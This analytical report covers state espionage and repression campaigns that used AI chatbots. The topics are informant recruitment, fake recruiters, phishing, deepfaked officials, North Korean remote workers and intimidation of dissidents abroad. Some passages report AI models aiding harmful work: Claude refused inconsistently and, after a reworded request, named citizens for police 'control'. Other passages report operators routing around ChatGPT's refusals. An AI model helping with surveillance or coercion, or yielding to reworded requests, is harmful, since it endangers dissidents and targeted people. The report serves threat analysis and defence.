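An intelligence service would once have needed an analyst to read the chatter and an Arabic speaker to write the messages. Here, a person who could do neither job directed the work, with Claude as analyst, translator and coach. The Mojahedin's agent acted more independently, holding conversations with the cloned activist's contacts itself.

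Claude refused several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. Refusing the personas may have limited how many people the user could approach at once. But the refusals did not stop the operation, because much of the remaining work looks ordinary when each request is seen on its own. A translator given a friendly message in Arabic, for example, has little reason to suspect espionage. Claude had far more context than such a translator, including the profiles of people's weaknesses, so its refusals were also inconsistent.

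Anthropic judged with low confidence that the user was a contractor. The user's brochures for government clients fit that judgement, but they could also have come from an officer who had a side business or helped to write tenders. A contractor might have run the Syrian operation on commission or to demonstrate its abilities to a client. The user's role matters because a contractor would probably have passed any promising contact to someone else.

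Nobody has said publicly whether the user recruited anyone. Some people did reply, since Claude translated their replies, but it isn't known whether any of them took money or whether a case officer took over. An informant might have invented reports to get paid. Most of this would have happened outside Claude. The user presumably still has the profiles and contacts after losing the accounts.

Other users appear to have stopped at the first two stages. One China-based operator used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The dossier template had a section for each person's *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handle", a term that Communist Party officials use for leverage. Anthropic says a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month,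 work that once took many teams of analysts. An Iranian user built a similar system to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list of targets.

A dossier can be used for recruitment, blackmail or harassment, or it can go unread. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone approaching the cardinals or the others. These cases are good evidence that AI has made it easier to look for people's weaknesses, but they provide no evidence that anyone has exploited them.

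### Fake recruiters and consultancies

In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about Chinese recruiters. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that Chinese military intelligence was using thousands of job adverts, and that the warning was the partners' first joint bulletin of its kind.

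The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Canadian edition of the bulletin, describes how intelligence officers or their associates pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms outside China. They advertise for defence or foreign policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. After an online interview, the applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, and at some point moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Each report earns the writer between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, often paid from the account of someone the writer has never met.

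The trial report is useful to the recruiter even if it contains nothing secret, because it shows what the applicant knows and gets them used to being paid. By the time the client wants something confidential, refusing means giving up a source of income. The recruiter may never mention a government, which lets the recruit claim not to have known they were working for one.

People without a security clearance can also be targets. The bulletin lists academics, freelance writers and think tank employees, whose unclassified knowledge an intelligence service can combine with more sensitive reports.

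The bulletin doesn't mention AI. The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, and that this led to prosecutions, job losses and revoked security clearances. There is therefore better evidence that the recruiter method works in general than that it succeeded in any of the cases where investigators saw AI being used. China denies all of it and has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication", according to Daily Maverick's *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

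OpenAI has described an operation it named "Silver Lining Playbook", in which a group of ChatGPT users wrote emails for what looks like a front of the same type. They wrote in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company, which had a website and a page of staff, some of whom had LinkedIn profiles. But the users wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China instead of the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland business hours.

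The emails invited state-level US officials and policy analysts in business and finance to give paid advice. Users wanted each email to praise the recipient's public-sector background and promise bonuses and referral rewards while staying vague about the work. The emails then proposed a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai so that ChatGPT could tailor the message to that person's career.

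The same users asked where US federal agencies had their offices, how many federal staff worked in each state and which websites economists used to look for jobs. They also asked about Voice of America hosts and their past interviews. One asked for beginner-level instructions for installing a program that swaps faces during live video, and ChatGPT answered from the program's public documentation. The emails proposed video calls, so the user may have planned to appear on one with an invented face, but OpenAI doesn't report that this happened.

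An earlier operation, which OpenAI exposed in June 2025 and named "VAGue Focus", used three fronts. Focus Lens News and BrightWave Media Europe posed as media organisations, and Visionary Advisory Group posed as a geopolitical consultancy in Turkey. The users behind it described the fronts as cover for collecting intelligence. On X, they posed as journalists and wrote to real journalists and researchers, sometimes in public replies.

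These users had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic and financial policy, and offers to buy classified documents. This is clumsy compared with the patient method in the Five Eyes bulletin, because an unknown firm that offers so much money or asks for secrets so openly is obviously suspicious. The consultancy also carelessly left a Chinese label in the menu of its website's English contact page.

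In what looked like marketing material, the operation also claimed to use machine learning to find influential people on social media, and said it ran campaigns that recruited intelligence sources. OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website. The largest account had 17,000 followers, but it dated from 2014 and had been inactive for almost a decade, so the operators had probably taken it over. The material suggests that a contractor looking for clients ran the operation, though OpenAI named no company or agency.

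VAGue Focus and Silver Lining Playbook both probably came from China. The case for espionage is stronger in VAGue Focus because its users stated that purpose themselves. OpenAI concedes that some requests in Silver Lining Playbook looked like ordinary recruitment, and real consultancies also pay former officials for advice and flatter them in emails. The best evidence against Nimbus Hub is that its supposed Hong Kong staff seem not to have been who they claimed to be.

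Neither operation is known to have succeeded. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent the Nimbus Hub emails and saw no sign of replies. The VAGue Focus users seem to have gotten a few answers, but OpenAI could not tell whether they obtained any information. The Syrian case has much clearer evidence of real conversations.

AI makes some official advice on spotting recruiters less useful. The Government of Canada tells people to look for spelling mistakes and for profile photos that turn up in a reverse image search, but AI-written text and generated faces can pass these checks. Warning signs that have little to do with writing or pictures are now more useful, such as a company without a physical address, payments from an unrelated account, or an "expert" job that requires hardly any experience.

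Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received two such offers after publishing an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison" from a Singapore firm, who offered $300 an article plus unlimited bonuses. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name.

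The other recruiter, "Gregory Thompson", claimed to represent a New York firm and wanted advice on China's treatment of the Uyghurs. He later sent the reporters a link to a document and asked for their comments. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had sent to activists and Taiwanese officials while posing as ICIJ journalists. So the consultancy may have been after the reporters' files all along, rather than articles, and a click on the link might have given it access to them.

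### "Rapport-building phishing"

Phishing means tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Many phishing messages make the request straight away. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for a slower approach, in which a language model helps keep up a believable conversation until the target trusts the sender. The early stages are the same as in recruiting an informant, but a phishing target gives away access without meaning to.

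APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, used Google's Gemini model to prepare such approaches. The group searched for official email addresses and researched organisations' possible business partners to find a credible reason to write. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. For example, an academic who often speaks at conferences might well reply to someone posing as a conference organiser. The group also used Gemini to translate text and explain foreign phrases.

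Google Threat Intelligence Group does not report how many people replied to these personas or lost control of an account. Its examples of APT42's work mostly concern preparation, while its description of long AI-assisted conversations is more general. It reported productivity gains for late 2025, but no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

The link between research done with AI and a real attack is clearer for another group, which Google has not tied to any country. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it send phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This does not confirm that anyone fell for the messages.

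A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. A fake job offer is more convincing with the right title and salary. Genuine recruiters look up the same information, so a user's intent is hard to infer from the question alone.

By September 2026, Iranian operators were also using language models to help make more realistic faces, according to Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*. The models wrote detailed prompts for image generators, specifying even the studio lighting and skin texture. Google found this in influence operations, not in APT42's approaches to individuals, but a portrait that looks like a professional headshot would be at least as useful to a fake recruiter.

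Iran has also used fake recruiters on a larger scale. Mandiant found more than 35 fake recruiting websites with job offers and other content in Persian, which several social media accounts promoted. It had high confidence that the campaign was run for Iran's government, and saw a weak overlap with APT42. Mandiant compared the campaign to Iran's earlier surveillance of people the government considers domestic threats. Fake job sites suit that purpose because applicants identify themselves.

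### Callers who pose as officials

An impostor can impersonate a real official whom the target already trusts instead of inventing a recruiter. In September 2024 the office of US senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The two had met before. According to a Senate security notice quoted by SecurityWeek, the man on the video call that followed looked and sounded as Kuleba had in the past.

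The caller gave himself away by asking whether Cardin supported long-range missile strikes into Russian territory, insisting on an answer, and then raising political questions about the coming US election. Cardin and his staff ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. The deepfake had replaced weeks of trust-building, but the caller lost that advantage by pushing too hard.

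Intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran while investigators were still trying to identify the caller, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call*. No state has been publicly proved responsible. Russia had an obvious interest in the answer to the question about missiles, but Western governments were debating the issue at the time, so anyone who wanted an embarrassing quotation might have asked it. Judging by the Senate notice, the caller was probably trying to bait Cardin into commenting on a candidate. That would suit a propagandist or a prankster better than a spy who hoped to talk to the senator again.

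In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The senders tried to establish rapport before gaining access to personal accounts, a method close to the one Google describes. They can then use the contacts and past conversations in a compromised account to approach the next target.

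*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that someone had used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable, the impostor used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts, but it didn't know who was responsible.

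Signal made the approach more plausible because, as CyberScoop notes, senior US officials had regularly used the app for government business. Rubio's voice was also easy to copy because recordings of his speeches are public. A criminal could have done the same with commercial software, so the technique is weak evidence of who sent the messages.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) extends the timeline of such activity back to 2023 and adds officials' relatives and acquaintances to the list of targets. It calls the senders "malicious actors" without naming a state. Some of the impostors discussed current events with their targets, possibly to gather intelligence or just to keep the conversation going. Others asked for a wire transfer and were more likely to be ordinary fraudsters.

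## North Korean workers hired under false identities

North Korean remote workers get inside organisations by applying for jobs under stolen or invented identities. They do the work from abroad and send their pay home. International sanctions have cut North Korea off from most ordinary ways of earning foreign money. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) describes a July 2026 alert in which 11 countries warned that such wages help pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

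### A name, a career and thousands of applications

A worker first needs an identity that will pass a background check, and a real American's name is useful because records of that person already exist. Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get work at 40 US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. He was sentenced to five years in prison.

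*People, Process, Personas*, a 2026 report by the US security firm Nisos, describes a group of up to 22 workers who bought identity details for $20 to $200 an item. They attached the details to new email and LinkedIn accounts and gave each other references. They also got driving licences through state websites and changed the photos to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. This combines impersonation with a fake persona, because the workers used a real person's name with a different face and an invented career.

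AI helps these workers most with the invented parts of their identities. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes workers, probably based in China, who ran at least 22 personas, some with profile photos from a face-swapping service. The workers also set up custom ChatGPT assistants for individual personas, each with a backstory and instructions to answer interview questions in character. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that North Korean workers were using AI to put their own faces into stolen identity documents.

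The forgeries can still be poor. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Huntress in which two employees of one company submitted Chinese identity cards. Their photos of the backs showed identical damage because both were of the same card.

AI tools, such as the automated résumé writing that OpenAI found, also let a small group apply for many jobs. Nisos counted at least 166,893 applications from the group it studied between December 2024 and September 2025, or 25 to 30 a day for each worker. The applications led to more than 21,645 interviews and at least 76 job offers.

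That is one offer for about every 2,200 applications and 285 interviews. Some of the interviews were probably successive rounds for the same job, but the success rate is still very low. The group could keep applying anyway because each tailored application took almost no effort.

### The interview

Recorded Future studied recordings that the workers had made of their own video calls. Software transcribed the interviewer's questions, and the workers pasted them into ChatGPT and read out the replies, often word for word, even when the answer was wrong. Members of the group that Nisos investigated displayed the answers over the video window so they could read while seeming to look at the interviewer. They also practised their accents with a training app.

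There is less evidence that workers alter their faces or voices during calls. British guidance from September 2024 listed refusal to appear on video as a warning sign. By January 2025, the FBI had warned that applicants used face-swapping tools in interviews. Microsoft found workers experimenting with voice-changing software that year but had not seen them combine AI voice and video. The workers in Recorded Future's recordings were willing to appear on camera.

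Some groups pay another person to do the interviews. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) describes documents in which the people who manage the profiles hire separate "callers" for phone screens and technical interviews. Flare, a security firm, thinks North Korea is deliberately recruiting people from Iran, Syria and Saudi Arabia. One recruiter asked a candidate from a sanctioned country whether they were comfortable working under someone else's identity. The use of paid callers suggests that a chatbot can't get just any candidate through an interview.

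### The laptop host

A company usually mails a laptop to its new employee, so the worker needs an address in the right country. A helper there receives the laptop, connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection looks local to the employer. A home with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona for North Korean workers. Fortune (2025) reports that she accepted the laptops, installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms for the workers. Photos from a 2023 raid show devices labelled with the company and stolen identity for each. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

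Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, about 1 per cent of that income. Helpers who also pose as the employee can ask for much more. The group in Nisos' investigation offered Americans half the salary and looked for people in financial trouble on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites. It paid $300 to someone who would only take a drug test.

AI adds little at this stage. Some ChatGPT users had it draft messages to recruit hosts, but a person still has to receive the laptop and plug it in. The scheme therefore depends on people whom police can find and arrest. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Two more hosts, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison in 2026. The Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth hosts sentenced in five months.

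### The daily work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) sorts North Korean workers' use of Claude by task. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 per cent, general programming 26 per cent, interview preparation 10 per cent and server-side development 3 per cent. About 80 per cent of the use was consistent with the workers already having jobs.

Anthropic concluded that these workers apparently could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally in English without Claude. In examples Anthropic reconstructed for its report, they ask how to use Outlook, what a smiley means and what a colleague meant by the "first picnic of the season". Yet they passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers. Anthropic's statement that some worked at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, not its own data.

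Anthropic's conclusion may be too strong for North Korean workers in general, because its records mostly capture those who need Claude constantly. Many honest developers also have AI write much of their code, so the volume of coding requests is weak evidence of how skilled these workers are. The very basic questions are better evidence that some of them lacked the skills for their jobs.

The workers also get help from other people. Some members of the group Nisos studied passed their tasks to outsiders they called "bidders". In one of Recorded Future's recordings, a worker's contact on Telegram says the worker should try to get an easy assignment because it is the contact's birthday and they'll be away.

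Anthropic expects AI to let each worker hold more jobs at once. Recorded Future's recordings show one worker interviewing at a physical therapy technology company as "Michael Brown" while employed at an AI company as "Patrick". But workers still have to appear in some meetings themselves, and these can conflict. Workers skipped meetings at existing jobs to interview for new ones, and their managers noticed. One manager praised a worker's coding but complained about a last-minute absence and poor communication.

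The pay then goes through payment services, cryptocurrency, shell companies and helpers' accounts. In a case in Georgia, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said the vast majority of the wages had gone to the workers overseas. Recorded Future says the money ultimately finances North Korea's military and nuclear programmes.

### Confirmed cases and estimates

Court cases give the most reliable figures, but they cover only schemes that investigators have found. *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Kejia Wang was sentenced to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months for running laptop farms with more than 80 stolen identities. The Justice Department said their scheme brought in more than $5 million. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports newer charges against two Americans,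 Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo.

Estimates of the whole trade are far larger. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) gives one from US authorities and another from DTEX, which sells protection against insider threats.

| Case or estimate | Type of evidence | Employers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Conviction | 309 in the US | More than $17 million |
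| Wang and Wang | Conviction | More than 100 | More than $5 million |
| Didenko | Conviction | 40 | Agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million |
| Bostelle and Pena Carrillo | Charges, not yet proven | About 70 | More than $3 million |
| Group tracked by Nisos | Company investigation | 76 job offers, not confirmed hires | Not known |
| Workers tracked by Recorded Future | Company investigation | At least 10, after applying to more than 1,100 | Not known |
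| US authorities | Estimate for 2024 | Not given | $800 million |
| DTEX | Estimate per year | Not given | About $864 million |

The employer counts in the table can't be added together, because the same company may appear in more than one case. The Chapman and Wang schemes together earned about $22 million over several years, while the US estimate for 2024 alone is about 36 times that. The estimate could be right, because only schemes that investigators uncover reach court.

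Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* cites a 2023 estimate by a United Nations panel of 3,000 to 10,000 workers, so an income of $800 million would mean $80,000 to $267,000 per worker. Nisos saw salaries of about $55,000 to $230,000 per job. The $800 million figure is therefore plausible if there are close to 10,000 workers, or if most of a smaller number hold several well-paid jobs. It looks too high if many of them do low-paid freelance work. A figure of 100,000 workers also circulates, but it includes North Koreans in factories and on building sites abroad.

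Figures from raids can also be confusing. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices. An FBI official quoted in North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) said that each laptop "potentially represents one company". But the devices also include equipment for controlling laptops remotely, so the number of companies is probably lower than 187. Park connects the seizures to a scheme with more than 70 victims, apparently the one in the Bostelle indictment. The Justice Department didn't answer when Greig asked whether the raids and the arrests were linked.

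The range of known employers is growing. In October 2026 South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case, at a private company. The five suspected workers Huntress reported in 2026 included people in sales, marketing and healthcare, so a company that checks only its software developers could miss such workers. According to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*, an FBI official said in July 2026 that a North Korean had done remote contract work inside a US federal agency.

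### Wages, theft and extortion

Most of these workers seem to want a salary. The group tracked by Nisos concentrated on earning wages and avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have caught them. These workers have still infiltrated the company, but wanting to keep the salary gives them a reason to behave well, since stealing from the employer would likely lose them the job.

This reason disappears once the employer finds out. A large New Zealand business hired a North Korean contractor who used fake identity documents and had a local citizen operate the laptop. The business exposed the contractor, who then threatened to publish commercially sensitive information. The business ended the contract and refused to pay. Google reported in April 2025 that such extortion attempts had increased since October 2024, and suggested that pressure from US law enforcement might be a cause. If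 so, catching more workers could lead to more extortion, at least from those who still have company data.

Some workers steal while they are employed. HR Dive reports that US authorities charged four North Koreans with taking cryptocurrency then worth more than $900,000 from two companies, one in Atlanta and one in Serbia. One such theft can bring in more than a worker would earn in several years, so cryptocurrency companies face a greater risk than most employers.

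The evidence of espionage is harder to interpret. Flare has high confidence that North Koreans target US defence contractors, which pay well and hold military secrets. Workers in Recorded Future's investigation recorded internal meetings, which could be a sign of spying. But they also recorded their job interviews, and someone with poor English might want to replay a meeting to understand it. Even a worker who cares only about the salary gives North Korea access that it could use later.

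### How much AI explains

Chapman's scheme, one of the largest that US prosecutors have charged, ran from October 2020 to October 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the scheme had been running for about two years before workers had a capable chatbot. It depended on stolen identities, a willing host and employers used to hiring people they had never met.

Anthropic agrees that the scheme predates language models but argues that AI has removed its main constraint. North Korea used to train its workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out. If people who can barely code can now hold a developer's job, it can send out many more. The Claude users are good evidence that such people exist, but Anthropic doesn't show that the total number of workers has grown, and estimates of the total are too vague to tell.

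The investigator known as ZachXBT offers a simpler explanation in CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*. ZachXBT calls the workers "in no way sophisticated" but persistent, and partly blames negligent hiring teams that become defensive when warned. Nisos's figures fit this view, since 76 offers from nearly 167,000 applications look more like persistence than skilful deception. AI makes it easier to persist, though, so the two explanations complement each other.

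AI has probably helped these workers most with sending more applications and with what unskilled workers can do once hired. It has helped much less with obtaining identities and finding hosts. US prosecutors could test this by using the records they have seized to compare how many jobs each worker got, and how long they kept them, before and after 2023.

### What employers can check

Ordinary background checks are poor at detecting a stolen identity because the records belong to a real person. The group that Nisos tracked also had ways to get past reference calls, licence checks and drug tests. In a video interview, the person on screen may be reading a chatbot's answers or standing in for the worker.

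New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre now urges employers to interview remote staff face to face and have them collect their equipment in person. This should stop a worker who is in China or North Korea and whose only helper is someone hosting the laptop. It could still fail if an American plays the employee throughout while a North Korean does the work. The check would at least make the fraud more expensive, because such a stand-in wants up to half the salary and can't easily appear as several different people at one company.

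Checks after hiring have caught some workers. In February 2026, an Australian partner of Huntress became suspicious of three employees who presented themselves as Chinese. Huntress found repeated connections through services that hide a user's location in six months of login records. Fewer than half of each account's actions fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, or 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. The peak alone is weak evidence because it is also mid-morning in Sydney, but together with the hidden locations and suspicious documents it made a good case. Huntress also found traces of remote-control hardware in laptops' records of connected devices.

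Recorded Future lists dozens of other precautions from the US and South Korean governments and security experts. They include comparing a laptop's location with the employee's logins, refusing to send equipment to an address that isn't on the person's identity documents, and checking that the bank account matches the name. The list has no figures on how well they work, so the best support for them is individual cases like Huntress's.

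Some interviewers ask applicants to insult Kim Jong-un, whom North Koreans must treat as sacred. In a video that spread in April 2026, a suspected North Korean pretended not to understand the request and then ended the call. The test takes little effort, but an honest applicant may also refuse because the request is odd, and someone from another country who is hired to take the call can pass easily.

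## Intimidating critics abroad

Some states also try to silence people they can't easily arrest, such as dissidents who have moved abroad. AI companies have found Chinese and Iranian users, many with links to security agencies, using chatbots for this. These users mostly relied on chatbots for the research and paperwork needed to prepare threats, and seldom for the threats themselves.

### What makes a threat coercive

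Coercion requires a threatened or imposed harm, a demand (even one the target has to guess), and a target who is able to comply.

A case reported by ICIJ meets all three conditions. In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, a Chinese artist living in France, was about to address a rally in Paris during a state visit by Xi Jinping. Police in China phoned his parents' home and told his father to meet them in the middle of the night. They warned that if Jiang embarrassed the "big leader", it would be difficult for them to handle. The police left the harm vague, but the demand was clear, and Jiang could have met it by staying silent. He gave the speech anyway, so the coercion failed.

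Harassment harms someone without a specific demand. Hundreds of insults under a dissident's posts are harassment, but they start to work as coercion if the dissident notices that they stop whenever the posting stops. A smear aims to change other people's opinion of the target, so it can work even if the target never sees it. Surveillance can't coerce anyone by itself, because a state can watch people for years without their knowledge. False complaints that get a dissident's account suspended aren't quite coercion either, because they silence the dissident without offering a choice.

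A covert influence operation works best if nobody suspects that a state is behind it. Coercion is hard to combine with that secrecy because it requires a demand. A threat works only if the target has some idea of what would make it stop.

Transnational repression is a wider term than coercion. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) applies it to everything from online harassment to killings. ECNL (2026), a European centre for civil society law, writes that the digital forms let states exert coercive influence without security forces on the spot. When a state threatens relatives who stayed behind, as in Jiang's case, the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* calls it "coercion by proxy".

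### The "cyber special operations" reports

OpenAI learned most of what it knows about China's "cyber special operations" from one ChatGPT account. According to Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, the user regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on the work, a habit that OpenAI likened to keeping a diary. One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together the reports described more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. They also recorded failures, such as posts that hardly anyone shared, which makes them more believable than if they had listed only successes.

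The most clearly coercive act in the reports has the weakest evidence. The user wrote that Chinese operators had disguised themselves as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. An immigrant could easily fear losing the right to stay, and could comply by keeping quiet. The fake identity also hid China's role in the threat. But the user didn't name the dissident, and a private warning leaves no public trace, so OpenAI could not check the story. It is also unclear whether the operators appeared in person.

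The account of the forged court documents also comes only from the user, who quoted a Chinese security official. The official said that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform, hoping to trick it into taking down a dissident's content. According to the official, the attempt was not carried through but showed potential. The platform could search its legal requests for the forgery, but OpenAI doesn't name it.

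In another report, the user described a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X. Operators supposedly used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, privately send it images of terrorism and file false complaints. The user also suggested that some complaints included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. This is the most direct use of AI against critics in the reports, but outsiders can't see the private messages or complaints.

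OpenAI found public traces of several other acts the user described. One was a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and photos of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August, and OpenAI found an X account, named as Jie's "funeral committee", that had posted an obituary on 24 August. Nobody demanded anything of Jie, so this was harassment or a smear, though someone who sees a picture of their own gravestone could well take it as a death threat.

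The user also wrote that the teams had built a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The site's name in the report, "pro-Japan exhibition hall", matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network. Publishing personal details is closer to coercion than publishing the false obituary, because it exposes the victim to further harm and carries an implied demand to stop criticising the government.

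Another target was Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the user, operators insulted Hui, provoked angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. They also made dozens of copies of Hui's account so that people searching for it would find a fake. In November 2025 OpenAI saw that X had restricted the real account and that copies appeared in search results. It also found five copies on Bluesky, all dating from the same day in December 2024. The copies are good evidence of a campaign. The restriction fits the user's story, but only X can say whether the false complaints caused it.

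The false obituary and the website were public before OpenAI caught the user, so the user could have learned about them from the news and claimed credit. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi is better evidence that the user had inside knowledge, because the user described it to ChatGPT before it began.

### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister, Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her. The draft had six parts:

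- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- using fake email accounts to complain to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration, in the name of foreign residents
- stirring up anger over the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing public anger at US tariffs and away from China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI doesn't mention a refusal this time. The status report covered five of the six parts but left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had started the dispute. It also claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

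The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but didn't stop the campaign. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group probably used another model to prepare the campaign. That is likely, since the user's other reports mention locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. But the user already had a six-part draft, so the operators may not have needed a model to finish the plan.

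The status report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October. It appeared with memes about tariffs and a doctored photo that put Takaichi next to a member of a nationalist group. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese, and one YouTube channel used both versions. The operators had probably corrected their own mistake. The original hashtag was rare and appeared just as the user reported launching it, which would be hard to explain if the user had no contact with the operators.

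One X account also connects this campaign to the harassment of dissidents. In November it posted the hashtag five times. Its only earlier posts were nine replies in January insulting Teacher Li and Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group.

OpenAI's models don't seem to have made any of this material. Another model made at least some of it, since one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

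Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By 28 November no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The posts on X typically got no response. OpenAI may have missed some material, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Takaichi won a landslide election victory early in 2026, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. The result is weak evidence either way about the campaign's effect, but posts with so few views can't have changed many votes.

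The campaign was covert influence rather than coercion. The operators seem to have wanted to punish Takaichi for her criticism, but they made no demand of her. They also hid China's role, so other politicians could hardly have taken the campaign as a warning to stay silent.

In Axios' report, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo calls the wider effort "industrialized". The word describes the number of staff better than the results. One unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts got more than 300 shares or comments. Posts targeting a dissident don't always need a large audience, though, because a gravestone photo with ten views can still be effective if one of the viewers is the dissident's mother.

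### Files on worshippers, marchers and petitioners

The Chinese users in Anthropic's September 2026 report were mostly collecting information. The religious affairs desk that looked for leverage over cardinals and other religious leaders also recorded people's birthplaces, immigration dates and social media accounts. Immigration dates could help officials work out who still has close family in China. The desk also gathered floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings, which are of little use for studying anyone's opinions but could help someone plan a break-in or a disruption, though Anthropic doesn't report either.

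Some of the targets were not prominent, including a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. The state would have had little reason to worry about the instructor's public influence, so it may have been interested in the person's students and contacts.

Anthropic also banned users connected to city police and state security bodies in China. One local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on activists and human rights groups abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organisers often publish such details, so Claude may not have revealed any secrets. But a bureau in China has little use for the route of a Canadian march unless someone will be there, perhaps to photograph the marchers. Anthropic calls this "pre-operational" research, but it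 doesn't report that anyone went.

A user whom Anthropic describes as a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but when the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance grouped them by what officials should do to them, such as stopping them on their way to file a petition, summoning them for a coercive "talk" or monitoring their movements and communications.

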